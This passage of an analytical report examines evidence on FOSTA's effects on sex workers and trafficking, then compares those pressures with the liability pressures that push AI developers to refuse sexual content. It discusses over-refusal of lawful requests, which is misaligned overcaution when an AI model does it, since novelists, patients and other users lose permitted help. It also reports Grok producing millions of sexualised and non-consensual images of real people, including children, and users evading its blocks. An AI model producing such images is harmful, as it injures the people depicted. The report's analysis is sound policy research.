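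The groups did differ in how safe they felt afterwards. Overall, 57.5% said they felt less safe, felt watched or were anxious about what they did online. The figure was 78% for a combined group of non-binary people, trans men and others, 57% for cisgender women, 47% for trans women and 43% for cisgender men. By race, it was 74% among non-Black people of colour, 55% among white people and 49% among Black people. These differences are statistically significant (*p* = 0.014 for gender and 0.024 for race), but the researchers ran many comparisons on small groups, which can produce one or two results this strong by chance. The disability result (*p* < 0.001) is less likely to be due to chance.

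In a submission to the FTC, the Woodhull Freedom Foundation summarised the survey as finding effects that "stratify along the lines of race, gender, and ability". This fairly describes how safe people felt, at least for race and gender, but is misleading about who lost accounts. The only significant difference on income was that disabled people were less likely to report that theirs had fallen.

Jones interviewed 34 escorts who were transmasculine (people assigned female at birth who identify with masculinity) or non-binary. The interviews can explain how a shutdown might hurt some groups more than others, but not how often it did. Many paid advertising sites had categories only for men and women, or only for men, women and trans women. Craigslist and Backpage had not sorted people in that way. London, a non-binary escort in the United States, had a few regular clients from the free sites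 who knew London as a woman. London could not afford to lose them without a way to find new clients, and so put off starting testosterone, a harm that a questionnaire about income would not have recorded.

### Users in other countries

FOSTA applies to companies that many people outside the United States use. Jones interviewed escorts in eight countries, but the account of effects abroad relies mainly on two people. Luke, in Canada, pointed out that Craigslist had removed its personals section there too. Coen, in Australia, said bookings dropped as soon as the American sites closed, and had received one in the previous two weeks.

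Coen had already cut prices from 300 to 200 dollars because demand was lower after Coen started working as a trans man, so it is hard to say how much of the later trouble the closures caused. Much of Coen's income had also come from Backpage, which FOSTA did not close. Jones calls the law a "transnational disaster", which is too strong a conclusion to draw from two interviews, but the basic point is sound. When an American company deletes a section worldwide, its caution about American law also affects people in places where the work may be legal.

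### Trafficking survivors, LGBTQ creators, educators and artists

Some of the people who lost these sites were trafficking survivors, whom the law was supposed to help. Ten of Blunt and Wolf's 98 online respondents had experienced trafficking by their own definition. One described a man who found all her clients and controlled all the money. It took her three years to escape him. A survivor who now works independently needs to screen clients as much as anyone, and probably has more reason than most to avoid a manager. In the survey by Majic and colleagues, about 9% of those who described hardships said that managers, agencies or pimps had approached them after they lost an account. Neither survey separates survivors' losses from those of other sex workers, so they don't show whether survivors lost more.

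The evidence on LGBTQ people overlaps heavily with the evidence on sex workers, since 78 of Blunt and Wolf's 98 online respondents identified as LGBTQ. The evidence on people outside sex work is much thinner. The blogging site Tumblr banned adult content in December 2018, and Majic and colleagues list this among the responses to FOSTA. But Apple also removed Tumblr from its app store around that time, so FOSTA was not the only pressure on the site.

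Platforms can also hide a person's posts from searches and feeds without closing the account, a practice that users call shadowbanning. Blunt and Wolf mention reports that social media companies had done this to posts with the tags "woman", "curvy" and "breastfeeding". A health educator who posts about breastfeeding could lose her audience this way without breaking a rule. These reports don't show how common shadowbanning is, and users can rarely confirm that it is happening to them. When Majic and colleagues asked sex workers whether their accounts were missing from search results, 44% said yes and 16% could not tell.

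Restrictions on sex workers can also affect political groups. *Posting into the Void* (Blunt, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) studied sex workers alongside activists and protesters, and noted that sex work pays for a good deal of unpaid activism. A campaign can therefore lose funding when a sex worker who funds it loses her income.

The evidence on artists and performers is mostly single cases. Majic and colleagues cite Carolina Are's 2021 study of her own experience of pole dancing and Instagram. In Polyester's *How the Online Safety Act is Destroying the Sex Work Community* (2026), an events organiser in Britain reports losing nine Instagram accounts in about a year. Two of them belonged to queer, sex-worker-led organisations that had together provided more than a thousand freelance jobs. The article blames Britain's Online Safety Act and automated moderation. One person's story cannot establish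 whether either caused the closures, and the case does not involve FOSTA. It does illustrate how closing one account can take work away from hundreds of people who never posted anything.

Both surveys included only people who had done sex work, so they cannot be used to estimate how many sex educators or artists lost an audience.

### How reliable the figures are

Both surveys reached people through advocacy groups and social media. So did COYOTE RI (2019), a sex workers' rights organisation that collected 279 responses in the year after FOSTA passed and attributed them to the trust it had built over a decade. People who follow such groups are more likely to have heard of FOSTA and may be more willing to blame it. But people who lost every account or gave up sex work would probably never have seen the survey link, which biases the results in the other direction. It isn't clear which bias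 is larger.

The usual remedy is a random sample, but that requires a list of the whole population. No such list of sex workers exists, and most would have good reason to stay off it. Shah notes that there is no reliable figure even for the number of sex workers in the United States. Majic and colleagues add that people who risk arrest are more likely to answer honestly when a group they trust sends the survey. This is a good defence of the method, but it does not make the results representative. The 78.2% describes these 440 people, and the true share among all American sex workers who use platforms could be well above or below it. Majic and colleagues also point out that their respondents resemble those in a British survey of 641 sex workers. That is weak support, because the British researchers recruited in much the same way and could have missed the same kinds of people.

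Open links also attract impostors, particularly when a survey pays $20. Majic and colleagues received 2,850 responses in their first round and kept 211 after checking locations, completion times and contradictory answers. They then sent individual links to people they had vetted, and kept 229 of the 329 responses. They acknowledge that some impostors may have got through and that they may have discarded some genuine answers.

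All of these figures are self-reported. People generally know whether PayPal kept their money, but their answers are less reliable when they have to explain why their income fell or compare their lives before and after 2018 from memory. No researcher had asked a similar group the same questions before FOSTA. COYOTE RI opened its survey the week the law took effect, which was too late to provide a baseline because Craigslist had closed its personals three weeks earlier. By the time of the 2023 survey, the pandemic had also changed how many people worked online.

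Companies were already excluding sex workers before FOSTA, which is the most serious problem with attributing these losses to the law. Blunt and Wolf quote three people who lost payment accounts before it passed. PayPal closed one account around 2015, with $500 in it, and another about ten years before the survey, with roughly $400. Venmo closed the third in December 2017, when its owner was homeless and using it to collect donations. Majic and colleagues asked whether people had *ever* lost access to a platform, so their 78.2% may include losses from before FOSTA. Blunt and Wolf acknowledge the earlier exclusion and say their respondents blamed FOSTA for too much, including the loss of Backpage.

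The surveys are therefore much better evidence of what people lose when their accounts are closed than of how many accounts companies closed because of FOSTA. Evidence of those losses is probably more useful for a comparison with AI, because AI developers also exclude people under their own policies, and users lose the same things whether or not a law prompted the company to close their accounts.

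## Whether the shutdowns reduced trafficking or increased violence

Congress passed FOSTA to reduce sex trafficking, so a fair account of the law has to weigh its harm to sex workers against any benefit to trafficking victims. Opponents predicted that violence would rise once sex workers lost the sites where they screened clients, and the surveys could not settle whether it did. Citywide crime records offer a test of whether trafficking fell and violence rose, though a weaker one than either side tends to assume.

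### The case for closing the sites

Supporters of FOSTA argued for it largely by criticizing Backpage. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, by Zeng, Smith and Danaher, reports that the site received about 140,000 new advertisements a day in the United States in the six months before federal authorities seized it. The paper also cites the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects tips from the public. The center's reports of suspected child sex trafficking rose by 846% between 2010 and the middle of the decade, and about three quarters of them concerned advertisements on Backpage.

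Tips are only suspicions, and their number may rise because people have become more alert. Backpage was also so dominant that it would probably have drawn the most tips even if its advertisements were no worse than its rivals'. But a Senate investigation concluded in 2017 that the company had knowingly facilitated sex trafficking, including of minors. People had submitted advertisements containing terms such as "school girl" and "amber alert", the American name for a public alert about an abducted child.

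When victims and their families sued Backpage, courts consistently held that Section 230 protected it. Supporters of FOSTA wanted to allow such lawsuits to proceed. They also expected the threat of lawsuits and state prosecutions to make the remaining sites monitor their advertisements more closely.

The seizure of Backpage weakened part of this argument, because federal prosecutors didn't need the new law to act. They charged seven people on 93 counts, according to *The Backpage.com Bust*, from the Helsinki Commission, a US government human-rights body. But the prosecution didn't help victims who wanted to sue, and they had the strongest complaint about the old law.

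Some supporters had a broader aim. Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019), in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?*, call the sex trade "inherently violent", whether indoors or on the street. Feifer is a founding co-chair of World Without Exploitation, a movement against trafficking and sexual exploitation. On this view, a website that makes prostitution easier to arrange exposes more women to harm, even if it also helps some of them screen clients.

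Earlier research gave both sides some support. Zeng and colleagues cite a study of 150 countries that linked legal prostitution to more trafficking, and another of Rhode Island, where decriminalising indoor prostitution enlarged the market but reduced reported rapes by 30%.

### Two events in five days

FOSTA became law five days after the seizure of Backpage, and GAO concluded that they happened too close together to attribute later changes in the market to either one. For example, many operators moved their sites overseas to avoid American prosecution, and either event could have prompted the moves.

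Supporters who credit FOSTA with the fall in advertising after Backpage was seized may be crediting the wrong event, much like critics who blame the law for the loss of the site. Warren (2024), a US senator, was more careful in a letter asking two federal departments to study the law, calling the research to date "limited" and attributing the early signs of harm to FOSTA and the closure of Backpage together.

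### The opening of Craigslist's erotic section

The best-known evidence that advertising sites protect women comes from when these sites were opening. Starting in 2002, Craigslist added an "erotic services" section to its pages for different cities at different times, without publicity. In *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024) compared cities that had just gained the section with cities that did not yet have it. They concluded that the section probably reduced female homicides by 12 to 18% and reported rapes of women by 7 to 9%.

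The estimates changed before publication. The first draft, *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (2017), put the fall in homicides at 17.4%. A month later, slides by Cunningham and colleagues gave a range of 1 to 17% and called the rape estimates imprecise. A 2019 draft lowered the main homicide figure to 10% and dropped the section on rape. The published article includes rape again. Its section headings show that it also addresses a known bias in staggered comparisons, which can arise when cities that already have the Craigslist section serve as the comparison group for cities that get it later.

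Several checks in the 2017 draft support a causal explanation. Murders of men, manslaughter and killings of women by acquaintances did not fall when the erotic section opened. Craigslist had no effect on murders of women when it arrived without the section. A general fall in crime or the spread of the internet would probably have affected some of these results too.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that some women moved from the street to indoor work, and that the section helped them find safer or regular clients. Clients may also have behaved better because an online exchange leaves a record. The draft had no direct data on whether these changes happened for the women whose deaths the site supposedly prevented. It relied instead on 344,561 client reviews from The Erotic Review, a site where clients rate sex workers. Feifer and colleagues object that clients brag and lie in such reviews,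 and that the section had no significant effect on how often reviewers mentioned screening.

Their most serious objection is that the estimated effect is implausibly large. According to the 2019 draft, a 10% fall meant about 175 fewer murders a year in the cities it covered. Feifer and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.7% of murdered women are involved in the sex trade. If about 3,500 women are murdered in the United States each year, about 95 of them are sex workers, so the site could hardly have saved 175 sex workers a year in a sample of cities.

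Figures in the 2017 draft lead to much the same problem. The draft cites estimates of 23 full-time female prostitutes per 100,000 people, and 204 homicides a year per 100,000 such women. The United States had about 290 million people in the early 2000s, so these rates imply about 67,000 women and 136 homicides a year.

Police records badly undercount murdered sex workers, so their true share of murdered women could be higher than the 2.7% estimate. But for the published range of 12 to 18% to come entirely from sex workers, they would have to make up at least that share of murdered women, which is four to seven times the estimate. The site may well have saved lives, but probably fewer than the article estimates, unless it also protected women outside the sex trade in some way nobody has explained.

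Other parts of the critique are less persuasive. Feifer and colleagues argue that the murder rate was already falling across the country, but comparing cities removes any trend the cities share. A local change would distort the result only if it tended to coincide with the opening of the section. Feifer and colleagues also say that they "did not investigate" the mathematics. They are right, though, that a lower murder rate does not amount to safety, and they cite a Chicago study in which half of the women working for escort services reported forced sex.

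*Negotiated Safety?* (Tjaden and Makin, 2024), a later study of Backpage, is consistent with the Craigslist research. It examined 120 metropolitan and smaller urban areas from 2004 to 2018 and found that greater interest in Backpage was associated with fewer female homicides. This is weaker evidence of causation, because interest in a website can change along with many other things that affect crime.

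### Comparing cities after the shutdowns

If opening these sites made women safer, closing them might have made women less safe. Zeng and colleagues tested for this, and for an effect on trafficking, by comparing 153 cities of at least 100,000 people. Backpage and Craigslist's personals closed everywhere at once, so no city kept access to them. But earlier use had varied widely between cities, from about 430 to more than 37,000 sex advertisements a month per 100,000 residents, with an average of about 5,400. Any effect of the closures should have been larger where people had used the sites more.

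Suppose one city lost 2,000 advertisements a month per 100,000 residents in the closures, and another lost 10,000. Monthly prostitution arrests per 100,000 residents then rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in the first city and from 4.0 to 4.7 in the second. The second city's increase was 0.4 larger (0.7 against 0.3) and it lost 8,000 more advertisements, which gives an effect of 0.05 arrests for every 1,000 advertisements lost. The closures then account for 0.1 of the increase in the first city and 0.5 in the second, which leaves 0.2 in each for whatever else was happening nationally.

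This is a difference-in-differences calculation. Zeng and colleagues applied the same idea to all their cities, using monthly data for 2017 and 2018. In simplified form, their model is

outcome = *city* + *month* + *β* × *advertisements* × *after*,

where *city* is each city's usual level, *month* is the change common to all cities, *advertisements* is the city's earlier use of the two sites, and *after* is 1 from April 2018 and 0 before. The number of interest is *β*, the effect per advertisement lost.

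The method assumes that without the closures, heavy and light users of the sites would have followed the same trend. They did so in the months before April 2018, as far as the data can show. As a further test, Zeng and colleagues applied the model to advertisements on other sites, which had clearly increased. They estimated that each lost advertisement led to an average of 0.405 new ones elsewhere (95% confidence interval 0.295 to 0.515).

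For crime, the model found no statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

| Monthly outcome per 100,000 residents | Average | Change per 1,000 advertisements lost (95% interval) | Overall change (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostitution arrests | 2.78 | +0.053 (−0.010 to +0.116) | +5.7% (−1% to +13%) |
| Reported sex trafficking cases | 0.10 | −0.0004 (−0.0057 to +0.0048) | −2.5% (−33% to +28%) |
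| Female homicides | 0.29 | −0.0008 (−0.0122 to +0.0105) | −1.6% (−23% to +20%) |
| Reported rapes | 10.66 | +0.039 (−0.069 to +0.147) | +2.0% (−4% to +8%) |

Each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The percentage intervals are the central percentages reported by Zeng and colleagues, scaled in the same proportion.

Zeng and colleagues call these null results "precisely estimated", which is reasonable for rape but not for homicide or trafficking. If opening Craigslist's section cut female homicides by 12 to 18%, fully reversing that effect would raise them by 14 to 22%, and most of that range falls inside the interval. The study therefore doesn't refute the Craigslist research on homicide. Its result for rape is harder to reconcile with the published estimate, because reversing a fall of 7 to 9% would mean a rise of about 8 to 10%, at or beyond the upper end of the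 interval.

The trafficking result is just as uncertain. The closures could have reduced or increased reported cases by a quarter without the study detecting the change. Supporters of FOSTA cannot cite this result as evidence that the closures worked, but it does not show that they failed either.

The result for prostitution arrests comes closest to statistical significance (*p* = 0.099). Even a real increase would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more people were working on the street or that the police were looking harder for it.

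When Zeng and colleagues added cities of 50,000 to 100,000 people, the estimated change in female homicides went from a fall of 1.6% to a rise of about 8.6%. Neither estimate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.356 for the second). Most of these smaller cities have no murders of women in a typical month, so a single death can change their figures a lot.

The study also does not isolate FOSTA's effect, as its authors acknowledge. A city with many advertisements on Backpage probably had many sex workers, so the law's other effects would have been stronger there too. Comparing cities cannot separate those effects from the effects of losing the two sites.

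### Where the advertising went

Zeng and colleagues think crime changed little because the market moved so quickly to other sites. Advertising fell sharply after the closures but was close to its earlier level within six months. By the seventh month, each advertisement lost from Backpage or Craigslist had led to about 0.73 new ones on the other sites in the data. The true figure could be higher, because the data cover only 14 major sites, or lower, because some people may have posted the same advertisement on several of them.

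New sites were easy to find. Google searches for terms such as "Backpage alternative site" peaked in late April 2018, and nearly all the remaining sites in the study appeared in the first 20 results. Many looked and worked much like the old ones.

More than 75% of the increase went to sites based outside the United States. Some sites also changed countries. Doublelist moved its registration from the United States to Paris in March 2018, and Tryst moved to Britain that August. These sites could still advertise American sex workers to American clients, but prosecutors and trafficking victims would have more trouble reaching their owners.

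According to GAO, when Craigslist removed its "adult" section in September 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, which became the market leader. No single site replaced Backpage in 2018. The head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors the trade, told GAO that the new operators may not be able to afford staff who can screen advertisements, as Backpage had done. Spam and scams increased on the advertising sites, and some clients turned to review boards and sugar-dating sites.

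Closing many sites at once might disrupt the market more. Zeng and colleagues cite research on film piracy in Britain, where blocking one large site sent users to others, but blocking 19 sites together reduced piracy. They suggest that internet providers could similarly block foreign sex advertising, but concede that nobody knows whether this would reduce trafficking. Blocking these sites would also remove the alternatives that sex workers found in 2018. If violence did not visibly rise because sex workers moved to other sites, a more effective shutdown could do more harm than the one Zeng and colleagues studied.

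### How sex workers could be worse off without a rise in city crime

The null results and the surveys can both be correct because they measure different things. In the surveys, many sex workers reported losing income, and some reported losing ways to screen clients.

Murder is too rare for homicide data to show much about a small group. At the average rate in the study, a city of 500,000 people has about 17 female homicides a year. If 2.7% of the victims are sex workers, roughly one sex worker is murdered every two years. Even if the murder rate among sex workers doubled, there would be only one more death every two years, and female homicides overall would rise by 2.7%. That change is far too small for the study to detect, since its interval runs from −23% to +20%.

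Rape is more common, but the FBI figures do not show which victims are sex workers. If sex workers made up 3% of the people who report a rape, and their reports rose by half, the total would rise by 1.5%, which the study could not distinguish from zero. Sex workers who fear arrest may also not go to the police. The city figures therefore cannot confirm or refute a COYOTE RI survey, cited by the campaign group Fight for the Future (2025), in which 39% of sex workers reported more assaults.

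Advertising recovered, but some of the people who had advertised before may not have. Those who could pay the new sites' fees may have returned to work sooner than those who had depended on free advertisements, some of whom may not have returned at all. Newcomers could have replaced them in the count, so the total could recover despite their losses.

Clients also returned more slowly than advertisements. Zeng and colleagues found that visits to the ten leading escort sites had fallen to about half their earlier level after one month and recovered to 64% after six. Smaller sites probably took some of the missing traffic. But if nearly as many advertisements were competing for noticeably fewer visitors, many sex workers would have earned less even after finding a new site. This fits what sex workers told the researchers.

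The study also ends in December 2018, nine months after the closures began. Zeng and colleagues think later effects are unlikely, since the other sites were still growing. Their view seems reasonable for the loss of the two sites but less reasonable for FOSTA, because platforms could keep changing their rules for years.

### Effects on investigations

Some police had long considered these sites a burden. The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, sued Craigslist after estimating that his department had spent 3,120 hours and about $105,000 on 156 arrests connected with the site in 2008. Other police considered the sites useful because they kept evidence in one place, and warned that closing them would scatter trafficking to less visible channels.

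The evidence from after 2018 mostly supports the second group. According to a 2019 FBI document cited by GAO, the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators "significantly decreased" after the seizure of Backpage. FBI officials explained that investigators knew the site well and that it had generally responded to legal requests for information. Foreign sites may ignore such requests, and investigators may then have to ask another government for help under a mutual legal assistance arrangement, which can take months or years.

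The move overseas also made it harder to prosecute the sites' owners. Prosecutors often rely on company emails and financial records to prove what an owner intended. An owner who keeps servers in one country and bank accounts in another can make much of that evidence hard to obtain. Some trafficking also moved to social media, dating and messaging apps, where users can use false names and messages may be encrypted or disappear after being read.

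None of this excuses Backpage, because a company can answer subpoenas promptly and still profit from the crimes under investigation. Keeping such a site open so that the police can monitor it also lets traffickers keep selling victims there. Still, losing the ability to monitor the site would be easier to accept if closing it had clearly reduced trafficking.

The loss of evidence also makes it harder to tell whether the shutdowns affected trafficking. Zeng and colleagues used trafficking figures from police, charities and news reports, which include only discovered cases. One FBI operation in October 2017 caused such a large spike that the researchers excluded that month. If investigators found a smaller share of victims after Backpage closed, reported cases could have stayed level while trafficking increased.

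## Whether AI developers face the same pressures as platforms

FOSTA put pressure on companies that carried other people's advertisements and posts. Craigslist only hosted the massage advertisements it deleted, whereas a chatbot writes the love scene a user asks for and an image generator draws the picture. A developer is therefore more directly responsible for abuse than Craigslist was, which may make it more cautious. The loss to users also differs, because a refused user goes without an answer or a picture but usually keeps the account.

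### Liability for a model's own output

Section 230 protects a website from liability only for what other people post, and a model's reply is arguably the developer's own product. AI developers may therefore never have had the protection that FOSTA partly removed. A developer could argue that the user is the real author because the user supplies the request, but Craigslist had a much stronger argument because its users wrote their own ads.

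Without that protection, ordinary rules about negligence or defective products could apply. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that a complaint against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, accuses the company of failing to implement "industry-standard guardrails". Under a test like that, a developer can defend itself by showing that it took the same precautions as its competitors. The test may also push developers to adopt the same rules, since the company with the loosest rules is the easiest to sue.

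Families have also sued Character.AI, a service whose users chat with invented characters, over the deaths of children who used it. Those suits are about minors, and an adult's erotic conversation doesn't harm children. But a company that can't tell which users are adults may restrict everyone.

Congress has not settled any of this. One discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A sexual image might not count as unintended if a user had asked for it.

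### Grok in early 2026

The best argument for strict rules is what happened with Grok. In December 2025 xAI gave the chatbot the ability to edit images. Anyone on X, Elon Musk's social network, could ask Grok's account for a picture, and it would post the result publicly. Within weeks it had posted an enormous number of sexualised images of real people, including children.

There are two main estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, covered about 4.6 million images over 11 days. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it examined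 a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 images of children. The CCDH estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days.

"Sexualised" is a broader category than non-consensual intimate imagery. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the requests or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images must have been jokes people made about themselves. But if only one in ten was an intimate image made without its subject's consent, Grok still produced 300,000 of them in 11 days.

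The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children also needs care. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's sample counts, which imply that the estimate rests on about 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, though even the lower figure is appalling for a mainstream product. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and every sexualised image of a child as CSAM in the legal sense.

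X restricted the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January 2026 and added technical blocks on 14 January. The separate Grok app reportedly went on producing such images. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often Grok still produced them on X between 19 February and 27 March. They collected two million public conversations with Grok and analysed 50,041 in which it had made an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had produced it. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person pictured, so a few may have been consensual.

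Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition than CCDH, so the difference between 65% and 3% does not show how much X's changes reduced the share. Their study does show that the abuse continued after the changes, at a rate of a few percent on most days. About 81% of the people in the images looked feminine. Nearly a quarter were apparently private individuals rather than public figures, but the model that sorted people into these groups was right only 52% of the time when the researchers checked it.

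A small number of users accounted for much of the abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, and the nine most active were responsible for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended every account after its first case, it would have prevented up to 687 cases, or 45%, provided nobody returned under another name. It would have suspended about 4% of the people who asked Grok for images.

xAI seems to have lacked some basic precautions. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that two or three people made up Grok's safety team for most of 2025, when the service was growing towards an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. European law requires X to publish an annual assessment of the risks its service poses. None of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

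*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) reported that explicit images of real women were still on Grok. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against such images, and has begun suing users it accuses of evading its blocks.

The episode strongly supports strict rules about images of identifiable people and children, but it gives much less reason to restrict sexual content in general. Grok's victims were real people who had not consented, and a developer can protect such people without refusing a novelist's scene about two invented adults or a patient's question about pain. Rival developers already had safeguards. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, notes that most large systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, have measures meant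 to prevent sexual deepfakes.

### Regulators' responses

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. In Britain, the online safety regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission followed on 26 January, and Britain's data protection authority on 3 February.

X's first restriction came three or four days after Ofcom first contacted it, before any regulator on that list had opened a formal case. Public anger was also at its height, so Ofcom's contact may not have caused the change. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the agency narrowed its formal inquiry to illegal content in October and had still not reached a finding. The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December. As with FOSTA, the company changed its service long before anyone ruled on whether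 it had broken the law.

Ofcom (2026) also said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, because Britain's Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. The act mostly does not apply to images that a chatbot makes for one person in a private conversation, unless they are pornographic, in which case the service must check the user's age. The person who asks for an image can still be breaking the law. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, even if nobody else sees it. Possessing a sexual image of a child is also illegal there, whether or not the image is artificial.

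Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If the court agreed, people in the images could act against the developer directly, without waiting for a regulator.

Legal pressure seems to affect what platforms remove. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright infringement, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual. X had a clear legal reason to respond to the copyright notices, and it is hard to think of another reason for treating them as more urgent.

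### Two models of developer liability

Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the European Union's platform law could apply to Grok as part of X, but not to separate nudify apps. The EU closed that gap by amending its AI Act to ban AI systems that make CSAM or non-consensual intimate material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain the law's purpose, a developer can violate it by offering either a system intended for making such material or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These safeguards include refusal training and content filters. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely.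 A developer that discovers people getting around them must also take reasonable steps to correct this.

The ban on intimate material applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, which leaves much lawful content unaffected. It does not cover nude images of invented adults, medical images that a patient has agreed to, or changes to the background of an existing nude photograph. The recitals refer to images, video, audio and "similar material", so the novelist's written scene appears to fall outside the ban. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for most of these limits while the law was still in draft. They wanted the law to exclude fictional people from the ban and to protect developers with proper safeguards, because any safeguard can be defeated.

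A cautious developer could still refuse more than the EU requires. The main test of safeguards in the recitals is how much abuse they prevent, and a company that blocks all nudity will do well on that test. The EU ban would give its lawful users no legal claim if they objected. Still, a developer that refuses erotic fiction in Europe cannot plausibly blame this law.

Minnesota's law is harsher. From 1 August 2026, it bars companies from letting users make a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, describes it as a strict-liability law, meaning that a company can be liable even if it neither knew about nor intended the violation.

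The incentive that operated under FOSTA would be strongest here. If an image earns a developer five cents, a $500,000 penalty justifies refusing any request with more than a one in ten million chance of a violation. FOSTA at least required intent or knowledge, and the courts relied on those requirements when they narrowed it. Under strict liability, a developer with excellent safeguards is still liable for any violating image that gets through. The simplest precaution would be to stop editing photographs of people in any way that could expose skin, which would also prevent a performer from editing her own pictures. But the Minnesota law covers a much narrower subject than FOSTA did, and it gives developers no reason to refuse text, or images of people who do not exist.

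xAI sued to block the law, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", as Cortright (2026), in *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*, reports. A federal judge refused on 4 September, partly because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) carries the report). Kosseff thinks the appeal may settle what a company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable for what its AI produces. For over-refusal, that question probably matters more than the size of the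 penalty.

Neither law can explain the restrictions that already existed. OpenAI published its 2025 rules on sexual content before Grok's image scandal and before either ban. Other pressures, or the company's own view of what its product should do, must have been enough to produce those rules.

### Payment companies, app stores and investors

A developer also depends on companies that can cut it off without a trial. Apple and Google control the main app stores, and card networks and payment processors handle subscriptions. In January 2026 campaigners called on the app stores to remove Grok. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that on the day the ban began, the European Commission demanded to know what Apple, Google and Meta were doing to keep apps that make sexualised deepfakes from spreading on their platforms. An app store that has to answer that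 question has a reason to ask developers the same thing, but little reason to study the difference between a nudify tool and an app for lawful erotic art.

British law gives payment companies a formal role in enforcement. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom can also impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

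These powers and questions do not show that an app store or card network has made a leading chatbot refuse lawful sexual content. Sex workers' experience with PayPal and Venmo makes it plausible that payment companies would be heavy-handed, but those companies were closing the accounts of individuals with no bargaining power. They would not want to lose a developer with millions of subscribers. Payment pressure on the large developers remains a plausible guess, and the threat is probably much more serious for a small company that specialises in adult content.

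Investors can push AI developers to refuse more sexual content or less. Some may worry about scandal, but sexual content also attracts users, and OpenAI at one point planned to offer erotica to adults. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for "speed, edginess, and market value". This is an accusation, though the size of xAI's safety team makes it credible. If it is right, the hypothesis that liability drives AI developers to refuse too much needs qualifying, because xAI was subject to the same criminal laws on CSAM as its American competitors and made the opposite choice. A company's idea of its product and customers can evidently outweigh the legal risk, at least until regulators take notice.

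### What a refused user loses

The surveys of sex workers recorded lost clients, lost income and money stuck in closed accounts, none of which a chatbot's refusal normally causes. A patient who gets no answer about painful sex can reword the question, consult a medical website or ask a doctor, and a novelist can write a refused scene unaided. Refusals still do real harm, particularly to someone who asked a chatbot because she was too embarrassed to ask a person, but the harm is smaller than losing a livelihood. The survey percentages are therefore not estimates of the harm that AI refusals do.

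The comparison is closer when a developer suspends an account. Someone who uses a chatbot for work would lose saved conversations and a tool her job depends on, because of a request that may have been lawful. A sex worker who writes her advertisements with an AI system could also lose income if it repeatedly refused her requests, though she would still have her clients and savings.

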